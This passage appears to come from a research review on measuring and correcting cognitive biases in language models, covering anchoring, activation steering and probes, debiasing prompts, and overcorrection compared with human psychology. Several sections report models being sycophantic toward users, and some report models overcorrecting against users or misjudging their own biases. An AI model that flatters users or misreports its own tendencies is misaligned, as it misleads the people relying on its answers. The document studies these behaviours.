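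Those 4,096 numbers define a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If biased and unbiased cases fall in different parts of that space, a probe, which is a simple classifier, can learn to tell them apart from the activations alone. Activation steering goes further and moves the point. The usual recipe, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes, needs only two averages and a subtraction:

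v = mean activation with the bias − mean activation without it

h′ = h − αv

Here v is the bias direction, h is the model's current activation, h′ is the steered one, and α sets the strength.

Suppose a layer kept only two numbers per token, and their averages were (3, 1) with the bias and (1, 1) without it. Then v is (2, 0). With α = 1, steering changes a biased state of (3.5, 2) to (1.5, 2), which brings the first number close to its unbiased average and leaves the second unchanged. But steering subtracts v even when the bias is absent, so it would also move a clean prompt's state from (1, 2) to (−1, 2). The first number would then be as far below its unbiased average as the biased average is above it. Steering can therefore produce false corrections unless it is applied only when the bias is present.

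The formula also does not specify which prompts count as "with the bias". They could be those that contain a cue, those that recommend a biased way of thinking, or those where the cue changed the answer. Each choice gives a different v, and much of the disagreement about steering comes from this choice.

### Where anchoring appears

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* introduced SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. In 60 of them, the model first says whether the answer is higher or lower than an anchor. The other 40 are asked after an irrelevant number is mentioned. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions and people filtered them, preferring obscure facts such as how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. A question counted as clearly anchored if the shift in the model's answers was statistically reliable and large, meaning an anchoring index above 0.4 or an average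 change of more than 20%. The share of clearly anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B to 60.5% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The researchers then looked for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using ten questions on which it was anchored. They ran each prompt normally and saved the activations, then ran it again with random noise added to key words, including the anchor and the subject of the question. They repeated the noisy run while restoring one saved activation at a time. An activation mattered if restoring it moved the output back towards normal. Activations at the anchor mattered only before the middle layers, and the paper concludes that anchoring is shallow. Ten questions and one model are limited evidence for that conclusion. The noise also disturbs everything the model does with the number, including steps that do not bias the answer.

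The same paper tried to reduce anchoring by discounting early layers, which should work if the bias is simply a matter of those layers. It used DoLa, which compares an earlier layer's predictions with the final layer's. On the higher-or-lower questions, DoLa lowered the anchoring index from 0.463 to 0.393 at best for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.394 to 0.369 for Llama-3.1-8B. On the questions with irrelevant numbers, Qwen's share of clearly anchored questions stayed at 35.0% and Llama's rose from 29.0% to 38.9%.

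Other models also carry the effect at other depths. Owusu and colleagues gave 100 numerical questions, each with nine answer options, to base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt began with a slot machine stopping on a low or high number. In the control prompt, a string of Xs took the number's place. They measured

m = score of the correct option − score of the option equal to the anchor

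The anchor lowered m in all four models. The researchers estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the drop, then tested the ranking. They ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked connections, and replaced the activity everywhere else with activity from the anchored run:

recovery = (m with connections kept − m with none kept) ÷ (m in control run − m with none kept)

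A recovery of 1 means the kept connections account for the whole effect. The important connections began mostly in early layers in Llama, as the ten-question experiment suggested, and in the middle and late layers in Qwen.

Connections that carry an anchor's effect generally transfer well between base and instruction-tuned models. Averaged over all sizes of set, connections taken from the other version recovered between 0.90 and 0.99 of the effect. Transfer was poor mainly for small sets of connections and low anchors. The top 5% of connections in the Qwen base model recovered 0.917 of a low anchor's effect, but the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 0.291 when tested in the base model. There was no such loss with high anchors. A precise correction would have to work with small sets and low anchors, where transfer is weakest.

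### Confident models resist anchors, right or wrong

Owusu and Feldman tested whether a model's confidence indicates how likely an anchor is to move its answer. They used base, instruction-tuned and distilled versions of Llama and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the distilled versions were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1). One of the 50 questions said that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79, then asked how old Gandhi was when he died. They defined confidence as the highest probability the model gave to any of nine answers without the anchor, then measured how much probability the anchor shifted among the answers.

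When confidence was one standard deviation higher, the anchor moved 3.7 percentage points less probability on average. After adjusting for confidence, whether the control answer was correct made no reliable difference, so the slot machine's number moved about as much probability when the model was confident in a wrong age as when it was confident in the right one. High anchors moved more probability than low ones.

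Part of this link may be arithmetic. Models convert scores into probabilities along a curve that flattens near 0 and 1, so the same change in scores moves confident answers less. If an anchor raises a rival answer's score by one unit, an even split between two answers becomes 73% to 27%, while a 95% favourite drops only to 87%.

The relationship was more consistent across instruction-tuned and distilled models than across base models, whose confidence levels were not comparable. Measuring confidence this way requires a run without the anchor, which already supplies the control answer, so the measurement is mainly useful for predicting which kinds of question are at risk.

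### What the prompt results in CogBias measure

*CogBias* (April 2026) studies behaviour, probes and steering together. Huang and colleagues sorted biases into four families and used an existing test set for each. The 30 judgement biases, including anchoring, came from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The other three families were information-processing biases (related to the order of two texts), social biases (stereotypes) and response biases (picking the first option in an opinion question).

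The 40.5-point gain from debiasing prompts concerns response biases and depends on this score:

position independence = 1 − 2 × |share of answers choosing the first option − 0.5|

The models chose the first option about 78% of the time, which gives a score of 0.44. On this mix of questions, a model that ignored position would choose the first option 36.8% of the time and score 0.74. A model gets a perfect score only if it chooses the first option half the time, so a higher score does not always mean less bias.

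The prompts also differed in more than the instruction. The original version kept the survey's order of options, while the debiased version shuffled them. A model that always answered that living standards will "get better", which the survey lists first, would seem to favour the first option in the original version and much less so after shuffling, even though its answers stayed the same. The 40.5 points therefore cannot be credited to the instruction alone. In the study's other test of order, models judged the same two texts in both orders, and telling them that order was irrelevant reduced position independence by 0.9 points. That agrees with the result of Sumita and colleagues.

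For judgement biases, agreement with the control answer fell by 4.4 points on average, but the change varied widely between biases. Agreement fell from 42.8% to 21.8% for hyperbolic discounting (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later) and from 82.4% to 62.8% for the disposition effect (selling winning investments too early and holding losing ones too long). It rose from 17.7% to 24.3% for framing. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instructions may interfere with shortcuts that are valid in financial decisions.

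However, a mismatch with the control answer doesn't show which way the answer moved. The 21-point loss on hyperbolic discounting could mean that the models became more biased or that they overcorrected. The instruction to consider "only the objective facts and expected outcomes" might also change a model's choice between two rewards even without a cue. Separating these explanations would require control answers given under the same instruction.

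### A probe that recognised the instruction

The first probes in *CogBias* distinguished activations for a prompt containing the cue from activations for the same prompt plus a debiasing instruction. They were over 99% accurate on average, even at layer 0, where the model has barely begun to process the text. They also scored 100% on all 30 judgement biases, even though those biases differ from one another. Huang and colleagues concluded that the probes were detecting the instruction rather than the bias.

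They then redesigned the prompts so that both versions contained guidance. For judgement biases, one version included the claim that mental shortcuts "typically provide efficient and reasonable answers", and the other included the claim that they "can sometimes lead to systematic errors". New probes distinguished the two versions with 97.8% average accuracy, ranging from 93.9% for social biases to 99.8% for judgement biases. The paper presents this as evidence that the models represent biases as separate directions.

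The redesign does not fully solve the problem, because a probe can still succeed by recognising which piece of guidance the prompt contains. The accuracy figures fit that explanation. Huang and colleagues rejected their first probes because those probes were nearly perfect even in the earliest layers. On judgement biases, the redesigned probes averaged 99.82% over Llama's 80 layers, so accuracy in any one layer, including the earliest, cannot have been lower than about 86%.

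The labels also record what the prompt recommended rather than what the model did. A probe trained on them may be able to tell that a prompt encourages shortcuts, but it has not been trained to recognize an estimate shifted by an irrelevant number. When the researchers applied the probes to text as the models wrote it, the results varied widely. In Llama, the probes separated the two versions perfectly for social biases but did no better than chance for response biases.

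High probe accuracy is a poor guide to whether steering will work. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that how well a direction separated two groups did not predict how well it steered the model.

### Steering at one strength, testing at another

For steering, Huang and colleagues calculated v from the same pairs of prompts, so it points from guidance against trusting a shortcut toward guidance in favor of trusting it. Subtracting v is therefore closer to adding an internal warning than to deleting an anchor. They scaled v to length 1 and subtracted it at every token in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They tried 31 strengths from 0 to 3 in three layers of each model, with 100 test items per family.

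At the best settings, the share of biased responses fell by 26% to 32%. The abstract reports negligible loss of general ability for Llama and a loss of up to 19.0 points for Qwen, averaged over 25 benchmarks. But the researchers measured these losses at different intervention strengths from those that produced the reductions in bias.

| Biases | Model | Strength for headline reduction | Strength in ability tests | Fall in bias score at the tested strength | Change in ability (points) |
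|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Llama | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.062 | +0.07 |
| Judgement | Qwen | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.135 | −18.96 |
| Information processing | Llama | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.047 | +0.26 |
| Information processing | Qwen | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.128 | −10.80 |
| Social | Llama | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.087 | −0.85 |
| Social | Qwen | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.143 | −0.34 |
| Response | Llama | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.00 |
| Response | Qwen | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.151 | −1.06 |

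Llama kept its abilities when steering was 16 to 30 times weaker than that used for the headline reductions, but its bias score then fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. In early tests with stronger steering, accuracy on ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above. Those tests used a different set of layers, and the damage depends on the layer, so the figures may not apply to the final settings. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that Llama would be unharmed at a strength of 2.6.

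The bias score does not measure this kind of damage. On social questions, only a definite answer counts as biased, so a model that could no longer answer would get a perfect score of zero. In the early tests, strong steering brought the score to zero for all four families in both models.

Some of the 25 benchmarks could not show much damage either, because scores on them were already at or near zero without steering. Llama scored 0.5% on Winogrande, where guessing between the two options would give about 50%, and both models scored 0% on QuALITY. Formatting errors probably hid what the models could do. Qwen's average loss of 19.0 points includes such tests. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, steering against judgement biases lowered Qwen's score by 50.5 points.

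### Random directions work nearly as well

If v represents a bias, subtracting it should reduce that bias much more than subtracting a random direction of the same length. Huang and colleagues tested this against 100 random directions at a strength of 1.5, using 50 test items per family. The table shows the change in the bias score.

| Biases | Llama, learned | Llama, random | Qwen, learned | Qwen, random |
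|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

On average, the random directions reduced the bias 94% as much as the learned directions did, and did better in three of the eight comparisons. None of the eight differences was statistically reliable. The paper reports a 1.6% advantage for the learned directions and describes it as systematic, but the averages in the table differ by only 0.7 percentage points. Directions at right angles to the learned ones produced similar results.

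A direction calculated for one family lowered the bias score almost as much on the other families (by 0.13) as on its own (by 0.14).

This undermines most of the claim that steering can "surgically suppress" a bias. According to the appendix, too, any sufficiently large disturbance lowers the score. Learned directions may still have a small advantage, but 50 items per family were too few to confirm it. The paper also suggests that Llama and Qwen share a functional organisation, because bias fell along similar curves in both, with a correlation of 0.62. But if almost any disturbance lowers the score, and larger ones lower it further, the curves would be correlated even without a shared organisation.

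Steering can pass this kind of test. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared learned directions with three controls: directions of the same length, directions calculated from shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted unrelated prompts equally. The learned directions shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the controls had almost no effect. The failed control in *CogBias* is therefore evidence against only the directions tested there.

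### Directions based on changed answers

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues calculated their directions from the models' behavior. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The seven types of cue included a user's suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong labels, and an anchor in the form of a fabricated earlier answer attributed to the model.

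They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. They then split the prompts with the cue into those where the model switched to the answer the cue favoured and those where it kept the correct answer. They computed v as the first group's average activation minus the second's. Because both groups contain the cue, a probe cannot tell the groups apart just by detecting it.

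They tested each direction on a dataset not used to calculate it. They paired a prompt on which the model had switched its answer with one on which it had not, and measured how often the direction gave the switched prompt the higher score. Averaged over cues, this happened 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. These figures are much lower than the 97.8% in *CogBias*, but they measure how well the direction predicts whether a cue will change the answer, which is more useful.

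To correct the bias, Gupta and colleagues subtracted v at the last token of the prompt in every layer. For each model, they chose the strength that corrected the most errors while keeping at least 90% of the answers that were already correct. The last column of the table applies each model's average rates to its numbers of switched and unswitched answers.

| Model | Errors corrected | Errors corrected by a random direction | Correct answers kept | Approximate net gain per 1,000 prompts with a cue |
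|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 4.7% | 94.8% | 8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.7% | 1.6% | 92.8% | 76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.6% | 1.1% | 97.7% | 31 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.2% | 1.5% | 90.4% | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4% | 0.2% | 96.4% | 16 |

The learned directions corrected 4 to 31 times as many errors as random ones, which is good evidence that their effect is targeted. The effect was modest, though, and more than three-quarters of the errors remained in every model. Qwen had the highest correction rate but the smallest net gain, because it had more than three correct answers for every error and therefore more answers that could become wrong.

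Steering also did some harm when the cue was absent. The models had answered the same questions correctly without a cue, but steering lowered their accuracy to between 94% and 98%. Steering in a random direction left it at 99%. Even if Qwen lost only 20 correct answers per 1,000 prompts without a cue, steering every prompt would help overall only if more than about 72% of prompts contained one. For OLMo, the threshold would be between 21% and 44%, depending on where its accuracy fell between 94% and 98%. Gupta and colleagues suggest steering only when a detector finds a bias, which would reduce this harm but bring back the problem of false alarms.

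A direction that makes a model less responsive to users' suggestions could also make it reject good ones, and in practice users' suggestions are often right. Gupta and colleagues dropped every case in which the cue pointed to the correct answer, so their experiment did not measure this effect.

Directions for one cue partly worked on others, as they had in *CogBias*. With stronger steering on Llama, a cue's own direction corrected 29.2% of errors, another cue's direction corrected 21.9%, and a random direction corrected 0.8%, so the transfer here suggests some shared structure rather than general disruption. But although a user's suggestion and a fabricated earlier answer both pull the model towards a stated option, their directions in Llama pointed partly opposite ways, so a direction that corrects errors from one could work poorly on the other.

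The study also gives evidence about where such biases come from. Four of the five base models almost never switched to the answer the cue favoured. The Llama base model did so on 11 prompts, compared with about 5,950 for the instruction-tuned version. In OLMo, the first stage of tuning raised the rate from 5.3% to 57.7%. This seems to conflict with the conclusion of Itzhak and colleagues that pretraining does most to shape biases. The cues may explain the difference, since tuning teaches a model to attend to what a user says. By contrast, irrelevant numbers also shifted the base models Owusu and colleagues tested.

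All of these results come from single-letter answers with no written reasoning. In a pilot with chain-of-thought, Gupta and colleagues found a much weaker direction that had little in common with the original one. A correction calculated from immediate answers may therefore do little for a model that reasons first.

### Side effects and access

Steering along a direction that targets one behaviour can still affect others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) mapped the effects of steering on 67 behaviours in three open models and found widespread unintended changes. These were often asymmetric. For example, strengthening one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering the second weakened the first.

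Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that the standard steering method also shifts the targeted behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. They trace the problem to a few directions along which a tiny push causes large and erratic changes. These directions make up only 1% to 5% of the steering vector's squared length, but steering along them alone reversed the intended effect in 53% to 100% of cases. Steering can therefore reduce bias on average while making some individual decisions more biased.

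Suppressing a bias can harm performance on tasks that rely on what is being suppressed. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models away from judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a score that combines accuracy with a penalty for this bias, Qwen2.5-7B reached 95.0 in English with steering and 98.6 with fine-tuning. But performance on factual questions fell sharply as steering suppressed the influence of meaning. Factual questions require the knowledge of the world that a model may need to set aside in a logic problem, so someone would have to decide which prompts to steer.

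Steering also requires the model's weights, or a provider that allows changes to its activations. Huang and colleagues could therefore test GPT-4o-mini only with prompts. Most users of commercial models can control only the prompt and the number of runs. Even users with more access need separate directions for each model. Those for Llama and Qwen in *CogBias* were almost at right angles to each other. The anchoring pathways that Owusu and colleagues traced suggest that a correction should be checked again after further tuning.

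## Corrections that overshoot, and answering again without the cue

A warning, a rewritten prompt or a steered activation can each make a decision worse. The model in the earlier example estimates a quantity as 215 with no anchor, 190 after an anchor of 100 and 250 after an anchor of 400. The table shows four ways correcting it can go wrong.

| Failure | Example | How to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
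| Reversal of the bias | 230 after the low anchor, 200 after the high one | Compare the answers given after the two anchors |
| Shift of all answers | 300 after either anchor | Compare both answers with the control answer |
| Loss of relevant information | 215 after a reliable source reports 400 | Test prompts in which the number is informative |
| False correction | 195 after an anchor that had left the answer at 215 | Test prompts in which the cue has no effect |

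In the earlier worked example, the reversal gives an anchoring index of −0.10. The shift gives a perfect index of 0 but leaves both answers 85 units above the control answer, further from it than they were without correction.

How much relevant information a correction loses depends on how accurate the number is. If the reliable source is as accurate as the model's own estimate of 215, the best combined answer is halfway between 215 and the reported 400, at 307.5. A correction that returns the answer to 215 ignores the report. In a false correction, the original answer needed no change, so any change makes it worse.

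### Why people overcorrect

Psychologists found the same mixture of outcomes in people. In 1994, Wilson and Brekke reviewed experiments that drew people's attention to a biasing influence. According to the passages quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010), awareness sometimes removed all or part of the bias, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made people overcorrect. Overcorrection was common with priming, in which a recently activated idea influences a judgement. Someone who has just been thinking about kindness usually rates a stranger as kinder, but people who realise that the idea came to mind for an arbitrary reason often rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would.

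The usual explanation is that people cannot observe how far a cue has moved their judgement, so they guess and then adjust by the guess. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, set out this idea as the flexible correction model. To correct a judgement, a person must look for a bias, find a possible source, have a theory of the bias's direction and size, and be willing and able to adjust accordingly. In the simplest case,

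corrected answer = unbiased answer + actual bias − believed bias

Suppose a person would answer 215 without an anchor, and an anchor of 400 raises this by 35, to 250. If the person believes the anchor added 50, the corrected answer is 200. If an anchor of 100 lowered the answer by 25 and the person believes it took away 40, the corrected answer is 230. These are the reversed estimates in the table. If the anchor had no effect but the person believes it added 20, they make the false correction, from 215 to 195. If the person gets the direction wrong and thinks the high anchor lowered their answer by 20, they increase the error by raising the answer from 250 to 270.

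Petty and colleagues produced a false correction in an experiment with 56 students at Ohio State University. The students read a speech in favour of compulsory final exams. The speaker had either praised Ohio State or said that its students were less mature than those at Michigan, a rival university. Some students read with little attention, because the exams were ten years away and they had to memorise a seven-digit number. Others expected the exams the following year and had to memorise only one digit.

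Without a warning, the inattentive students rated the exams 12.14 after hearing from the likable speaker and 6.00 after hearing from the dislikable one, on a scale from −16 to 16. The attentive students rated them 9.00 and 8.43, so the speaker's likability hardly affected them. The researchers asked other students not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them. Both the attentive and inattentive groups adjusted their ratings, although the attentive students had almost nothing to correct. Averaged over the two groups, the exams were now rated higher after the dislikable speaker (11.64) than after the likable one (9.29). Each condition had only about seven students, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their exact size.

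Willingness to correct also matters. Midway through the study, Michigan's football team beat an undefeated Ohio State team. Students tested after the defeat were less inclined to set aside their feelings about the speaker, and the instruction had no effect on them.

People can also overcorrect when nobody tells them what the bias is. In *The Influence of Instructions to Correct for Bias on Social Judgments*, Khan, Dang and Mack (2014) had 130 women each read one of two versions of a conversation about a female student's mediocre grades. In one version, a male student asks ambiguously, "Have you thought about getting a tutor to help you out?" In the other, he rudely suggests an easier major, and the women judged him unfavourably whatever their views. After the ambiguous remark, women with traditional views of gender judged him more favourably than women with egalitarian views did, but the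 order reversed among women instructed beforehand to notice and adjust for any bias. The reversal shows that the two groups adjusted past each other, but not which judgements were better, because there is no correct opinion of the remark. Khan and colleagues note that people seem to know the direction of their bias but not always its size.

### Telling a model to ignore race and gender

In January 2026, Christian and Mazor published the most direct test of this problem in language models, *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 to make 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, pay an insurance claim or award a scholarship. Answering "yes" always favoured the person. Each decision came in eight versions, covering two genders and four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic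 and white), making 520 prompts. Another 65 blinded prompts left out race and gender and used "they", and the answers to these served as controls.

The scenarios came from an existing collection called DiscrimEval, but Christian and Mazor rebuilt them from fixed templates because the originals differed in more than race and gender. One scenario about joining the army described a 60-year-old Black woman as "young" and a 60-year-old white woman as "elderly". A model that treated these two applicants differently might have been responding to the adjective.

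The researchers measured each answer in logits, which express the balance between "yes" and "no":

answer in logits = ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")

At 0 logits, the two answers are equally likely. Each additional logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7, so 1 logit corresponds to a 73% chance of "yes" and 3 logits to 95%. The distance for a prompt is the absolute difference in logits between its answer and the blinded answer. For GPT-4.1 the average distance was 3.85 logits, which multiplies or divides the odds by 47. A shift of that size can raise the chance of "yes" from 50% to 98%, but it can also leave the decision unchanged. For example, a move from −8 to −4.15 logits raises the chance only from 0.03% to 1.6%. A large average distance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that many decisions flipped.

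The models then received one of three one-line instructions: not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, or to say what they would have decided "if you didn't know the gender or race of the person". On average across scenarios, the instructions reduced but did not eliminate the differences between groups. Both models still favoured Black applicants under all three, and Qwen's preference for women became slightly stronger under two. Meanwhile, individual answers moved further from the blinded ones.

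| Prompt | Average distance, Qwen2.5-7B (logits) | Average distance, GPT-4.1 (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Ignore" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| "If you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Group differences and distances can move in opposite directions because group differences compare the answers with each other, while distances compare them with the blinded answer. Suppose the blinded answer is 0 logits, and a model gives 2 for women and 1 for men. The gap between the groups is 1 and the average distance is 1.5. If an instruction moves both answers to 5, the gap disappears but the average distance rises to 5, which is the same failure as the two estimates of 300.

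Qwen answered "yes" more readily under all three instructions than it did to the blinded prompts, and GPT-4.1 did so under "ignore". Asking a model to answer as if it did not know made "yes" more likely, particularly when the blinded answer would have been "no". A lender who added this instruction to make loans fairer would also have changed how many loans the model approved.

Some of the added distance may come from the instructions themselves rather than from race and gender. The blinded prompts apparently contained only the ordinary request for an answer. A fairer comparison would add "do not discriminate" to them as well, to test whether the sentence makes a model more generous even when the prompt omits race and gender. For Qwen, the researchers also started the model's reply with a phrase that varied between instructions. The cause is therefore uncertain, but a user who adds the instruction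 gets the shifted answer either way.

In some scenarios, the correction reversed the bias. In the scholarship case, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67 logits, so a man's odds of a "yes" were about twice a woman's. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits, or about seven to one. In the same case, Qwen originally favoured women by 0.22 logits, but favoured men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate. These examples were selected from 65 scenarios, so they do not show how common reversals are. But an average over all scenarios would partly hide reversals, since one against men in one case can cancel a preference for men in another.

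Showing the model a redacted prompt in the same conversation did not solve the problem either. In the fourth row of the table, the conversation contained the full scenario, a request to remove race and gender, and a correctly redacted copy that the researchers had inserted as the model's own reply. The user then asked the model to consider only that copy. Differences between groups were no longer detectable, but the answers remained far from the blinded ones. GPT-4.1 became more inclined to say "yes" and Qwen more inclined to say "no". After a prompt rewrite, the model therefore needs to make its decision in a new conversation.

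### Instructions that turn a model against the user

Christian and Mazor found a clearer reversal in tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash the dishes, and gave each party's account in full. They labelled one account as the user's and the other as the opponent's, then asked the model to choose a side. Swapping the labels changed only which account was the user's. The researchers also reversed the order of the accounts and averaged the results.

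Moving the user's label from one party to the other changed support for a party by 16.10 logits in Qwen and 9.34 in GPT-4.1. Instructions hardly helped Qwen, whose shift stayed above 11 logits under all of them. Most instructions reduced GPT-4.1's shift to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits, but "Do not be sycophantic or biased in my favor" took it to −5.94, which means the model now sided against whichever party was the user.

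Newer models can overshoot in the same way. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested six models on 500 contested yes/no questions to which the user had added an opinion. Their score compares how often the model says "yes" when the user leans each way:

S = log₁₀(share of "yes" when the user suggests yes ÷ share of "yes" when the user suggests no)

A score of 0 means the suggestion makes no difference, and a negative score means the model leans away from the user. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic helped some models and made others worse. A more elaborate prompt, with ten worked examples, had the model consider the user's assumption, the opposite assumption and its own general knowledge before answering, which brought most models close to 0. With strongly worded opinions, for example, Llama 4 Scout ended at 0.06 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.02.

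Claude Haiku 4.5 initially leaned slightly against the user, with an average score of −0.059. With the elaborate prompt, it scored −0.081, −0.242 and −0.374 as the user's opinion became more certain. At −0.374, it said "yes" 42% as often when the user suggested yes as when the user suggested no. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ended slightly below 0, with scores from −0.015 to −0.093. The same prompt thus corrected some models but overcorrected Haiku 4.5, which had little sycophancy to remove.

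### Does the human account fit models?

The reversals resemble what the flexible correction model predicts. An instruction not to be biased "in my favor" specifies the direction of the correction but not its size. GPT-4.1 corrected in that direction but went too far, whereas the instruction to ignore which party was the user gave no direction and did not reverse the average. The same account would explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, since it was told to correct a bias it did not have, like the attentive students at Ohio State.

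The model would also need to know how it is biased, and the evidence suggests that models have only a general idea of how AI systems behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models from six laboratories to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, including how their decisions would vary with a person's race and gender. They then correlated the predictions with the measured rates, where 1 would mean that a model ranked the situations perfectly and 0 that its ranking was useless. The average correlation was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When they were asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general", it was 0.28. On DiscrimEval, the source of the scholarship case, the correlation was 0.26 both for predictions about themselves and for predictions about AI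 agents in general.

A model that corrects itself using such a theory would adjust for the bias of an average AI system, or perhaps of an average person. If its own bias runs opposite to the human direction, as most biases in Kraishan's tests did, the adjustment would enlarge it. However, Blandfort and Pawar also found that models described themselves as less harmful than AI agents in general. A model that underestimates its bias would likely correct too little, so poor self-knowledge alone does not explain overshooting.

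The general shift towards "yes" is harder to explain as a mistaken estimate of a known bias. If a model was correcting for an estimated bias in favour of women, it should have lowered its answers for women or raised them for men. It could have raised its answers for everyone if it treated any mention of race or gender as a sign that the applicant was at risk of unfair treatment, but it could equally have been responding to the tone of the instruction. Psychologists separate these possibilities in people by asking what direction and size of bias they expect, then checking whether their corrections match. The same test would work on models. Until someone runs it, the human account describes some reversals well but is not an established mechanism.

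Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models became better at predicting whether removing a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, would change their answer. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned from data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The improvement came from the data, with no sign that the models had special access to their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues also note that these predictions have little practical use, since anyone who can query the model can run the edited prompt.

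### Losing good information with the bad

A correction for sycophancy may make a model less responsive to everything it reads. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user and how often they adopted one attributed to a credible source, such as a textbook or an expert. The model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and for those the suggested answer was correct.

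Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the credible source 27% of the time, a difference of 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the credible source 98% of the time, a difference of 20 points. Opus was therefore more resistant to both sources but no more selective between them. Part of this contrast may reflect how confident each model was in its first answer.

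Shapira and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing each model with itself, with and without instructions against sycophancy. With the instructions, the models followed both the user and the credible source less often, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the four commercial models. The instructions mentioned only the user, yet the models also discounted textbooks and experts. Removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models also weakened corrections from reliable sources.

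In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) also distinguish giving way to a user who offers no evidence from changing an answer because of evidence. They argue that a correction should reduce only the former. They adjusted a steering direction to preserve responses to evidence, with modest gains that depended on the model.

The trade-off is probably not fixed. Bhalla and Gligorić report that their elaborate prompt did not suppress responses to genuine evidence. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, with the user tentatively suggesting the correct answer. After training with the paper's method, which is meant to help a model reason about a user's claim, Qwen accepted 79.6% of these suggestions, LLaMA2 72.1% and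 Mistral 64.8%. LLaMA2 accepted slightly more, 75.2%, with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but that did little to stop it from accepting wrong suggestions. The acceptance rate for correct suggestions is therefore informative only when compared with the rate for wrong ones.

### Asking a fresh copy

A language model can test how it would have answered without a piece of information, which a person can only imagine. Christian and Mazor gave Qwen and GPT-4.1 a tool that sends a prompt of the model's choice to a new copy of the same model and returns the reply. The copy doesn't see the original conversation, so if the prompt leaves out an applicant's race and gender, they cannot affect the copy's answer. The researchers call this self-blinding.

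Answering again without the cue avoids the step where people go wrong, which is estimating the bias's direction and size. Someone only has to identify the cue. If the cue had no effect, a copy of the model that doesn't see it will give the same answer apart from random variation, so a false alarm about an irrelevant detail does little harm beyond requiring an extra call. A warning, by contrast, can shift an answer that the cue hadn't affected. Removing the cue can still lose relevant information if the deleted words contained any.

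On their own, the models seldom used the tool, and when they did, they often used it badly. The table shows how often they called it and how many of those calls contained a gendered pronoun.

| Prompt | Qwen made a call | GPT-4.1 made a call | Qwen's calls with a gendered pronoun | GPT-4.1's calls with a gendered pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender already removed | 0% | 1% | – | – |
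| No instruction | 0% | 3% | – | – |
| "Do not discriminate" | 1% | 0% | – | – |
| "Ignore" | 30% | 24% | 78% | 33% |
| "If you didn't know" | 8% | 35% | 65% | 18% |

Even in the best case, GPT-4.1 made a call free of gendered pronouns in only about 29% of decisions (82% of 35%). Its calls under the last two instructions never stated the person's race or gender. Qwen stated the race in 7% to 8% of its calls and the gender in 10% to 16%. The models also sometimes sent the facts without the question, as if the copy could read the conversation. The low rate under "do not discriminate" matters because users would probably think of that instruction first.

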